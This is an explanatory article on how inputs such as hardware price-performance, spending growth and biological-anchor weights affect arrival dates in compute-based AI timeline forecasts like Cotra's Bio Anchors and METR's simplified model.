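# Inputs that barely move the arrival dates of compute-based AI timeline models

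## How a compute-based model turns inputs into an arrival date

Forecasters use compute-based timeline models to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, such as the ability to do any cognitive task that a human professional can do. They estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, then project how quickly AI developers' computing resources will grow. The arrival date is the year in which those resources become large enough. Since nobody knows the inputs exactly, forecasters normally enter ranges and get a spread of dates. They quote the median, the year by which the model gives a 50% chance of arrival.

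Forecasts of this kind predate the current AI industry by decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the human retina with robot-vision programs that do similar work and scaled the result up to the volume of the whole brain. He estimated that running a human-like mind would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), and expected machines of that power to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. More recent forecasters mostly estimate the total computation needed to train such a mind, rather than the rate needed to run one, but they turn the estimate into a date in the same way. The best-known modern example is Bio Anchors, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

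### The calculation

The first input is the training requirement, R, which is the amount of computation, in FLOP, that developers would need to train the AI in question with the algorithms of a fixed reference year. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The year is fixed because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training over time, and a forecaster who lowered R to reflect this while also crediting developers with the gain would count the same progress twice.

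Three trends bring developers closer to R. Training budgets grow, each dollar buys more FLOP (the price-performance of hardware), and better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Spending and price-performance together determine physical compute. Effective compute, C, is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms since the reference year.

All of these quantities grow by multiplication, so it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten. Something that grows tenfold in a year grows by 1 OOM, and something that doubles grows by 0.3. Let C₀ be effective compute today, in year t₀, and let g be the sum of the yearly growth of spending, hardware and algorithms in OOM. If g stays constant, effective compute in year T is C₀ × 10^(g × (T − t₀)). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives the arrival date:

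T = t₀ + (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀) / g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, calls the last step "a matter of simple division". As a rough example, GPT-3, the most advanced AI system of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson, who built a successor to Cotra's model, gives his median requirement as 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is 13 OOM more. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold, or 0.56 OOM, a year. Dividing 13 by 0.56 gives a little over 23 years, which puts the arrival date in 2043.

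In the actual models, growth rates can change over time, and R is a probability distribution, often a very wide one. Cotra's spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI explains that she also set aside 10% of the probability for the possibility that all of her estimates are far too low.

### Four models

**Bio Anchors** (Cotra, 2020) forecasts when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra defined transformative AI in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2021) as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. She drew R from six biological anchors, which are estimates that start from a biological quantity, such as the size of the human brain or the computation that all animals performed over evolutionary history. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* reports her results as a chance of more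 than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

**The Full Takeoff Model** (Davidson, 2023) adds a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the world's cognitive work does some of the research on chips and algorithms, bringing forward AI that can do all of that work. Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them. This ratio is the FLOP gap, and takeoff is the time taken to cross it. Over many runs with randomly drawn inputs, the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median arrival date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years, conditional on full automation becoming possible before 2100.

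**The AI Futures Model** (December 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems instead of using the brain as a reference point. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. The model forecasts when AI will automate all coding, and then how quickly AI will acquire research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The model has 33 parameters.

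**METR's simplified model** (February 2026) cuts these to eight. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, set it out in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It consists of two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

Here S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is its rate of improvement, L is human research labour, C is physical compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further progress becomes harder. In the second equation, C × S is effective compute, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and v sets how steeply it rises.

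These equations still contain a training requirement. Over Kwa's range for v, going from automating half of tasks to automating 99% takes another 3 to 8.4 OOM of effective compute. His median date for 99% automation is in 2032. He built the model in about 15 hours and describes its parameter values as educated guesses, so it is more useful as a check on the larger related model than as an independent forecast.

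### What an error costs

R and C₀ enter the formula only through their ratio. If a forecaster sets R too low by some factor, the true date is later than the forecast by the logarithm of that factor divided by g, whether arrival is five years away or fifty. Setting C₀ too high by the same factor has the same effect.

| Error in R or C₀ | g = 0.4 OOM a year | g = 0.56 OOM a year | g = 1 OOM a year |
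|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1 year |
| Thousandfold | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 3 years |
| Millionfold | 15 years | 11 years | 6 years |

Long arguments about a factor of three or ten can leave the forecast roughly where it began, mainly because exponential growth in compute covers a factor of ten in a year or two.

An error in g is more serious because it accumulates every year until the arrival date. A small error Δg moves the date by roughly Δg × (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C₀) / g², so the shift is larger when the gap between C₀ and R is larger. Cotra and Davidson both greatly underestimated g. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than they had assumed. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which runs Cotra's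 model on inputs from a forecasting tournament, also identifies the growth rates of spending and price-performance as inputs that could matter a good deal.

The table assumes constant growth. When growth speeds up or slows down, how far an error in R moves the arrival date depends on the growth rate around that date, because that is when developers must make up the difference. In METR's simplified model, physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, and the rate then declines to 1.25-fold by 2058. If algorithms did not improve, a tenfold error in R would move the arrival date by 2.4 years at 2.6-fold growth, 3.3 years at twofold growth and more than ten years at 1.25-fold growth.

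Davidson expects the opposite pattern. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimates that once AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, effective compute will probably rise more than fivefold a year, and could rise a hundredfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in R moves the arrival date by between six months and 1.4 years. The same disagreement about R can therefore barely move the date if AI is speeding up its own development when the requirement comes within reach, or move it by a decade if the growth of computing has nearly stopped.

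### Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions of the argument

The point about errors in a level is almost as old as the forecasts. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the field would progress faster if it gave supercomputers to a few researchers and fired the rest. Moravec replied that concentrating all the equipment on 1% of research sites would give each a hundred times more computing power, "about a seven year advantage". A hundredfold increase (two OOM) in seven years is 0.29 OOM a year, or a doubling roughly every twelve months, which matches the rate he reported for the late 1990s.

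In Moravec's small model, a baseline computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. With 1,000 researchers on baseline machines, AI arrives in year 20. If half of them are fired and the rest get twice the computing power, it arrives in year 19. If seven-eighths are fired and the rest get eight times the power, it arrives in year 17. Even with ten researchers on machines costing $10 million a year, the date comes forward only to year 14. Moravec doubted that so few people could make the necessary discoveries in time.

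Anders Sandberg, another commentator in the same exchange, thought that 100 million MIPS might be one or two orders of magnitude too low, and offered a rough alternative of 10 billion MIPS. At Moravec's growth rate, using Sandberg's figure would delay the forecast by about seven years.

Ray Kurzweil made a stronger version of the argument in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). Edward Rothstein had suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil supposed. Kurzweil replied that underestimating it by a factor of a thousand would delay arrival by nine years, a factor of a million by seventeen years and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. These figures imply growth of about 0.35 OOM a year. The argument also mattered for his own estimates, which were far apart. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), he put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations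 per second for a functional simulation and 10¹⁹ for one that reproduces the detail of every connection. By his 2000 figures, that gap of three OOM would delay arrival by nine years.

Kurzweil's arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that computing will keep improving at the old pace, which he did not defend in that reply. Making up for a billionfold error in the level takes another 25 years of growth at that pace, and a larger error would take longer.

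In the mid-1980s, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and expected a $10,000 computer to match it by about 2020 or 2030. As Moravec (2004) recounts in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he later raised the estimate tenfold and lowered the price of the machine to $1,000. Together, these changes required a hundred times more computing per dollar. His date stayed at about 2030 because new data showed that the cost of computing had been falling faster than he thought. The correction to the rate offset the correction to the target, so the date alone didn't show that the model had changed.

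None of this arithmetic applies if something other than computing power sets the pace of progress. Hanson also objected that many AI researchers believed their fields lacked encoded knowledge rather than faster machines, and that there is no reason to expect progress in such fields to track hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received enormous amounts of computing power, but held that computing power was the pacing factor at the time. Karnofsky acknowledges the same weakness in Bio Anchors, since developers also have to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to give an AI system enough practice at the hardest tasks. That last step could prove prohibitively difficult, in which case the date could be badly wrong even if the estimate of R is exactly right.

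### When a shift counts as small

Whether a shift of 2.5 years is small depends on the model's own spread of dates. An input is insensitive if varying it across its whole plausible range moves the median by little compared with that spread. In Bio Anchors, the 10% date is 2036 and the 80% date is 2100, so a 2.5-year shift is 4% of the 64-year interval. It is 13% of the 19 years between the 10% date and the median. The length of takeoff needs a separate scale. Davidson puts about 10% probability on a takeoff of less than three months and about 80% on one of less than ten years, so a six-month change covers about 5% of that range.

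Shifts should be reported in years as well as percentages, because every input looks unimportant in percentage terms if the model is vague enough. Cotra's median arrival date was 35 years away when she wrote, so a delay of 2.5 years would have lengthened the wait by 7%. Kwa's was less than seven years away, so the same delay would lengthen the wait by more than a third.

The interval can also be too narrow, which inflates every percentage calculated from it but doesn't change the shift in years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that Bio Anchors was overconfident because Cotra had entered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* supports this, reporting that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

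## Hardware price-performance in the Bio Anchors model

Forecasters can disagree about how much computation a dollar buys today, which affects C₀, or about how fast that amount is growing, which affects g. An error in g matters more the longer the wait. People debating Cotra's model have disagreed about both, often without separating the two.

### Cotra's prices

Cotra estimated in 2020 that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP of training computation, and expected that amount to double every 2.5 years. In 2022 she kept the doubling time but raised the starting figure almost tenfold. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the reasons. She had based her original estimate on Nvidia's V100 chip, although the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful. She had also used the ordinary rental price of a chip, about $1 an hour, but large companies pay a half to a third of that. And she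 had assumed that training runs use a third of a chip's peak speed, while developers had since reached about half.

If the first two corrections are 2.5 each and the third is 1.5, the combined factor is 9.4. Five more years of growth at her doubling time multiply that by four, which gives her revised 2025 forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

None of these reasons concerns the speed of progress, so the revision has a limited effect on the arrival date. At 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, a 9.4-fold correction brings arrival forward by 1.7 years. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra's median moved from 2050 to 2040. Most of that shift came from other changes in her views, above all her new view that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world.

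*Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts from Stanford's Existential Risks Initiative, explains that price-performance in Cotra's model follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially at first and leveling off after 6 OOM of improvement by 2100, half as many as in the previous 60 years. With a constant 2.5-year doubling time and no ceiling, hardware would gain 6 OOM in 50 years, so the ceiling matters mainly for arrival dates in the second half of the century.

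Cotra also sketched how chips could become about 144 times more cost-effective in roughly 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chip designs suited to deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers recover research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spread the purchase price over a longer chip life | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |

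The sixfold gain from chip design combines a threefold saving on moving data and a twofold gain from calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. A 144-fold improvement in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the model's rate.

The economic factors at the bottom of the table make the forecast less dependent on continued technical progress than it looks. If chip designs change more slowly, manufacturers and buyers can spread their costs over more years, so computation gets cheaper even if chips barely improve. By Cotra's figures, this can lower the price by at most a factor of eight (0.9 orders of magnitude), so it can't sustain the trend for long.

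Cotra considered her hardware price forecasts the part of the report most likely to contain mistakes that someone could already identify. She had not read the semiconductor industry's own technical forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. She thought her forecasts were reasonably solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that.

### The measured trend

Estimates of past price-performance trends vary, which limits their value as a guide. Grace (2017) found that computing had become ten times cheaper about every four years over the previous couple of decades, but that by two newer measures a tenfold improvement was taking about twelve years. She called the result tentative because prices and performance figures from different sources conflicted. An Epoch AI study later merged two datasets, covering 223 and 413 models of graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip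 used for most AI training. It found that price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years, which is Cotra's rate. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers typically used, the doubling time was nearer two years.

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman 2024) again came close to Cotra's forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI hardware, produced the most recent estimate, which is considerably higher at 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 by what buyers paid.

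| Estimate | Growth | Doubling time | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace, earlier decades | Tenfold in about 4 years | 1.2 years | 0.25 |
| Grace, trend as of 2017 | Tenfold in about 12 years | 3.6 years | 0.08 |
| Cotra's forecast | Doubling in 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 0.12 |
| Rahman | 30% a year | 2.6 years | 0.11 |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | 49% a year | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Twelve quarters is a short period to estimate a trend from, and growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Anyone fitting the trend in the summer of 2024 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

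A longer comparison supports the higher rate, though. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. Over the roughly nine years between them, that is also 0.17 OOM a year. A comparison of only two chips is weak evidence, but it suggests that the 49% figure isn't just the result of one product launch.

These measures count performance in different ways. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed on 32-bit numbers, although AI developers mostly train with shorter and faster formats. Epoch's recent estimate multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as an improvement. Cotra did count such gains, so by her definition price-performance may have grown faster than 49% a year if developers moved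 to lower precision over the period.

Chip prices also have to be converted to be compared with Cotra's starting figure, because they reflect a rate of computation, in FLOP/s, while her model needs a total, in FLOP. By the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. If a chip runs for four years at half its peak speed, that dollar yields 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If servers, electricity and cooling double the cost, the yield falls to 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, somewhat below Cotra's revised figure for 2025 but well within a factor of two. The chip lifetime and the extra costs are assumptions, so this is only a rough check.

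Even the current price of compute varies by buyer. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, largely because Google pays a manufacturing partner to produce its chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Two forecasters with correct data could therefore differ by 0.4 orders of magnitude in their estimates of performance per dollar if one used Google's costs and the other used the prices Nvidia's customers pay.

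### The superforecasters' inputs

The most thorough test of how much these disputes matter comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). The superforecasters predicted the lowest price of computing on a widely used processor, the amount spent on the largest AI experiment, and the efficiency of training an image classifier, with 31 or 32 of them answering each question.

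The Institute then put their answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and left her training requirement as it was. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the two sets of inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of the price of compute | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the most expensive training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
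| Doubling time of that spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the training requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Only on algorithms were the superforecasters more optimistic. Their inputs moved the median arrival date from about 2050 to about 2090:

| Inputs | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | About 2050 |
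| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

The aggressive row sets every input to the end of the superforecasters' 90% range that gives earlier dates, and the conservative row sets every input to the other end. Even the aggressive inputs gave later dates than Cotra's.

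A shift of 40 years is too large to call hardware and spending unimportant. The Institute attributes most of it to the growth of spending, which had the largest effect, and the halving time of the price of compute. It is less clear how much of the shift reflects a real disagreement about hardware, because tournament participants predicted retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. That difference alone accounts for a factor of two or three in the starting price, and comparing 2024 with 2025 accounts for another factor of 1.3.

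The halving times also differ partly because Cotra included savings specific to machine learning, such as lower precision and less data movement, which did not count towards the tournament question. The longer-term difference seems to come from new technologies such as optical computing. Some superforecasters mentioned these too, but gave more weight to physical limits, scarce materials, a possible war over Taiwan and the growing difficulty of further progress.

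To forecast spending, Cotra started from what a company might pay for a training run that could transform the economy, which she put at $100 billion by 2040, then worked out the growth needed to reach it from $1 billion in 2025. Many superforecasters instead multiplied the cost of existing training runs by a modest factor. By 2023, Epoch's estimates for the most expensive run already exceeded the superforecasters' forecast for 2024. Its estimates of price-performance also exceeded both Cotra's and the superforecasters' forecasts, though Cotra's were closer.

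The 2090 date comes from running Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs. When asked directly at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI (defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%) by 2070. The model gave 35% for the same year with their inputs. People who doubt the whole framework can supply inputs for it, but the result is mostly evidence of how the framework behaves.

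The Institute also checked whether the algorithm forecast was distorting the comparison. The tournament question concerned a narrow image-recognition task, and Cotra expected faster progress on such tasks than towards transformative AI, so she had lengthened the halving times from her sources. The Institute estimated that she had multiplied them by about 1.7 and did the same to the superforecasters' halving time. This raised it from 1.6 to 2.72 years but hardly changed the model's output.

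Another ceiling probably explains why the halving time has so little effect, even over 65 years. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra limited the total gain from algorithms to between 1 and 5 OOM, depending on the anchor. Algorithms gain 5 OOM in about 27 years with a halving time of 1.6 years, and in about 45 years, by around 2070, with a halving time of 2.72 years. Either way, they reach the ceiling before 2090. The robustness check therefore shows that the halving time matters little to a late date in a model with this ceiling. It doesn't show that algorithmic progress matters little, and the result could have been very different without the ceiling.

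### The effect of price alone

The Institute changed all the inputs together, so we can't tell from the 40-year shift how much the disagreement about hardware alone moves the arrival date. We can estimate this roughly with the arrival-date formula. Neither the Institute nor Cotra made the calculations below, which ignore the ceilings in her model.

A doubling every 2.5 years adds 0.120 OOM a year, and a doubling every 4.1 years adds 0.073. The superforecasters' slower improvement therefore lowers total growth by 0.047 OOM a year. The table shows how much this delays the arrival date in two situations. In the first, developers are 6 OOM short of the training requirement and effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, close to the 10.7-fold annual growth that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports. In the second, they are 15 OOM short and effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year. Cotra's inputs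 imply slightly slower growth than that after 2025, because she expected spending growth to slow.

| Change from Cotra's inputs | 6 OOM left, 1 OOM a year | 15 OOM left, 0.4 OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price halves every 4.1 years | 0.3 years later | 5 years later |
| Starting price-performance of 7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 years later | 1.8 years later |
| Both | 1.1 years later | 7.1 years later |
| Price-performance grows 49% a year | 0.3 years earlier | 4.4 years earlier |
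| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 0.6 years later | 10.1 years later |

The starting price matters more than the rate of improvement when 6 orders of magnitude remain, but the rate matters more when 15 remain, because the slower rate then has nearly four decades to take effect. The fivefold disagreement about the starting price changes the arrival date by less than two years in either case, and part of the disagreement disappears once both sides use the same year and the same kind of buyer.

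The latest measured trend is about as far above Cotra's forecast as the superforecasters' forecast was below it. Replacing her doubling time with the 2023–2025 figure would make the arrival date about four months earlier in the first case and more than four years earlier in the second.

Hardware prices also account for only about a third of the gap between the superforecasters' compute projections and Cotra's. By 2050, the superforecasters' inputs make the largest training run 5.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) smaller than Cotra's. Lower spending accounts for 3.5 OOM of that gap and higher hardware prices for 1.8 OOM, of which 1.1 comes from slower improvement and 0.7 from a higher starting price. Applying Cotra's limit on spending would slightly reduce the 3.5 OOM.

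The price halving time has a larger effect when the other inputs grow slowly, because growth then depends mostly on cheaper hardware. This explains why the Institute identified it as one of the two main drivers. Once algorithms have reached their ceiling, the superforecasters' inputs leave 0.073 OOM a year from cheaper hardware and 0.036 from higher spending. At that pace, covering another 5 OOM takes 46 years. With Cotra's price halving time it would take 32, so the same disagreement that moves the arrival date by four months in the fast case moves it by 14 years here. If spending doubled every 2.5 years instead, the difference would shrink to five years.

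Recent growth in AI computing power has come mostly from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's sales data, purchases of AI chips rose 16-fold in constant dollars, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in computing power sold. These figures cover the whole industry rather than a single training run.

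*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast was close on both spending and price-performance. Her large error was on algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of the 1.3-fold she forecast.

When the other inputs grow this fast, even a complete halt in price-performance improvement has little effect on the arrival date. If effective compute is growing 10.7-fold a year and developers are 6 orders of magnitude (OOM) short, losing the 0.17 OOM a year from price-performance delays arrival by 1.2 years, provided that spending and algorithms carry on as before. In the slower case, with 15 OOM left at 0.4 OOM a year, losing Cotra's 0.12 OOM a year would delay arrival by 16 years.

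Hardware price-performance hardly moves the arrival date when little more compute is needed and when spending and algorithms provide most of the growth. The Institute similarly notes that if the training requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with very short timelines. Both conditions could stop holding at the same time. Cotra expected spending on a single training run to level off at about 1% of the largest economy's GDP and then to grow with that economy, at around 3% a year. Spending would then add only 0.013 OOM a year, and cheaper hardware would supply about 90% of the growth in physical compute. If advanced AI has not arrived by then, the old disagreement over how quickly hardware prices halve will become one of the most important in the model.

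### If chips or power are scarce

Multiplying a budget by the computation that a dollar buys makes sense if developers can get as many chips as they can pay for, but less so if supply is limited. Suppose chipmakers can deliver a million AI chips this year, whatever buyers offer. If competition for them doubles the price, spending doubles, price-performance halves, and the industry gets the same computing power. A forecaster who missed the price rise would underestimate spending and overestimate price-performance, and the two errors would cancel out. They would not cancel if the forecaster had set spending independently, as Cotra did by tying it to a share of GDP.

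When chips are scarce, better chips still increase the computation available to a developer. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, but performs roughly 200 times as well. A developer who can obtain only a fixed number of chips benefits from the full 200-fold gain, which is about 0.26 OOM a year over nine years, compared with 0.17 for price-performance. The higher figure is probably too generous, since a larger chip also uses more silicon, memory and electricity, all of which may be scarce too. If electricity is the limit, the size of a training run depends on computation per unit of energy, so a chip that is cheaper but no more energy-efficient doesn't allow a larger run.

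It is hard to tell from price data whether supply is holding back training in 2026. Epoch's series counts chips when they are sold, so it includes chips that can't be used for training yet because they are in storage, waiting for a data centre to open. The more specific claims concern inference, the running of models after training. Vladimir Nesov, writing on an online forum, argues that serving the largest models takes about a gigawatt of computing with a lot of fast memory close to the processors. He expects Nvidia's systems to fall short for the largest models until 2028 or 2029, which would put any developer without access to Google's TPUs or another alternative at a disadvantage. This is one commentator's projection, and it does not show that training runs face the same limit. In the situation he describes, though, a developer with plenty of money could not buy the computing it needed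 at the usual price.

FLOP may be the wrong unit for measuring some computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write data, doubled only about every four years. When a chip spends much of its time waiting for data, extra FLOP/s help little, and a forecast based on price-performance will be too optimistic. A few superforecasters had argued that chip designers might shift their focus from raw speed to memory. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that compares inference hardware by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

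A forecaster who thinks supply is the main constraint could drop price and spending from the calculation and estimate the growth of usable computing power directly from chip production, performance per chip and available electricity. An error in that estimate would have the same effect as an equal error in the price trend. Growth 0.047 OOM a year slower than estimated would still delay arrival by four months in the fast case and five years in the slow one. But the plausible errors are much bigger, because supply can limit all of the growth in physical compute, including the large part that now comes from spending. If a shortage cut that growth from 3.6-fold to twofold a year while algorithms continued to improve threefold a year, covering 6 OOM would take 7.7 years instead of 5.8.

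## Weights among the middle biological anchors

Cotra was less certain about the training requirement than about prices or spending. Its median ranges from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP across her six anchors, which she combined by weighting each with a probability. The weights are judgments, and others could reasonably choose differently. Some changes to the weights hardly affect the arrival date, while others move it by a decade or more.

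### The six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) bases two of its anchors on a total amount of computation. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds (about 32 years), or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. She multiplies this by a thousand, partly because AI systems need far more experience than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. The evolution anchor covers the brains of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra treats the average ancestor as roughly equivalent to a nematode worm, and estimates that together these ancestors performed about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for 10¹⁶ seconds.

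The three neural-network anchors start from the size of the brain. Cotra assumes that the AI would use about ten times as much computation as a brain, and estimates the cost of training it from the way training costs grow in existing networks:

training requirement = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the computation the AI performs in a subjective second, the time it takes the AI to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate of F is 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, which she puts at about 3 × 10¹⁴. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed, with α at about 0.8. H, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience the AI needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. The horizon might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a research project.

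Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. So she split it into three ranges, each covering a factor of a thousand.

The genome anchor uses the same F but far fewer parameters, one for each of the 750 million bytes in the human genome. Its horizon is between one and 32 years.

| Anchor | Starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
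|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
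| None of these | More than evolution | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights partly from the top down. She thought there was a 90% chance that the computation of evolution or less would be enough, and an 80% chance that the long-horizon requirement or less would be. After she chose weights for the four lower-compute anchors, 15% was left for the long horizon and 10% for evolution.

She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that companies could already have trained transformative AI for a modest sum. The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 was for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and it cost around $1 million. To reflect this, she removed all requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP from every anchor's distribution, and some of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This cut about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

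She doubted the genome anchor for a similar reason. By her formula, training a small network to pick up new video games as quickly as a person does would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 prices. If the size of the genome determined how many examples the network needed, the cost would be only two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried without much success to build systems that learn new skills this quickly, which suggested to her that the lower figure was wrong.

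She gave the medium horizon the largest weight because she thought developers could avoid most of the years-long training that the long horizon implies. For example, they could reward an AI for steps that a human expert judges promising, or teach it short steps of reasoning that it can chain together. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post releasing the report, she warned that the numbers were still changing and that many inputs weren't pinned down well.

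### From weights to dates

For each year, Cotra calculates the largest training run that developers could afford and the share of each anchor's distribution that falls below it. She multiplies these shares by the weights and adds them up to get the probability that enough compute is available by that year. The "none of these" category contributes nothing before 2100, so the total can't exceed 90% this century. Epoch AI reports a probability of about 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

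Cotra's assumptions about algorithmic progress also differ between anchors. She halves the long-horizon requirement every two years, up to a total saving of 4 orders of magnitude (OOM), but halves the short-horizon requirement only every three years, up to 2 OOM. The gap therefore shrinks from 7 OOM in 2020 to about 5 by the early 2050s.

The weights are also nearly symmetrical. The three anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 35%, as do the long horizon, evolution and "none of these". If the distributions didn't overlap, the median of the whole mixture would equal that of the medium-horizon anchor.

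### What happens when weight moves

Let m be the median of the mixture in OOM. If a forecaster moves weight w from anchor a to a more expensive anchor b, the probability that the requirement is below m falls by w × [Fa(m) − Fb(m)], where Fa(m) and Fb(m) are the probabilities that each anchor gives to a requirement below m. The median must rise until it has made up the difference. If f is the density of the mixture at m, meaning the probability it contains per OOM, the shift is approximately:

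Δm = w × [Fa(m) − Fb(m)] / f

Suppose w is 0.10 and f is 0.08 per OOM. If one anchor gives a 60% chance of a requirement below m and the other gives 50%, the median rises by 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.08, or 0.13 OOM. At 0.4 OOM a year, this delays arrival by about four months. If the two probabilities are 90% and 20%, the median rises by 0.9 OOM, which delays arrival by 2.2 years. Moving the anchors further apart would add little, because the difference between two probabilities can't be more than 1.

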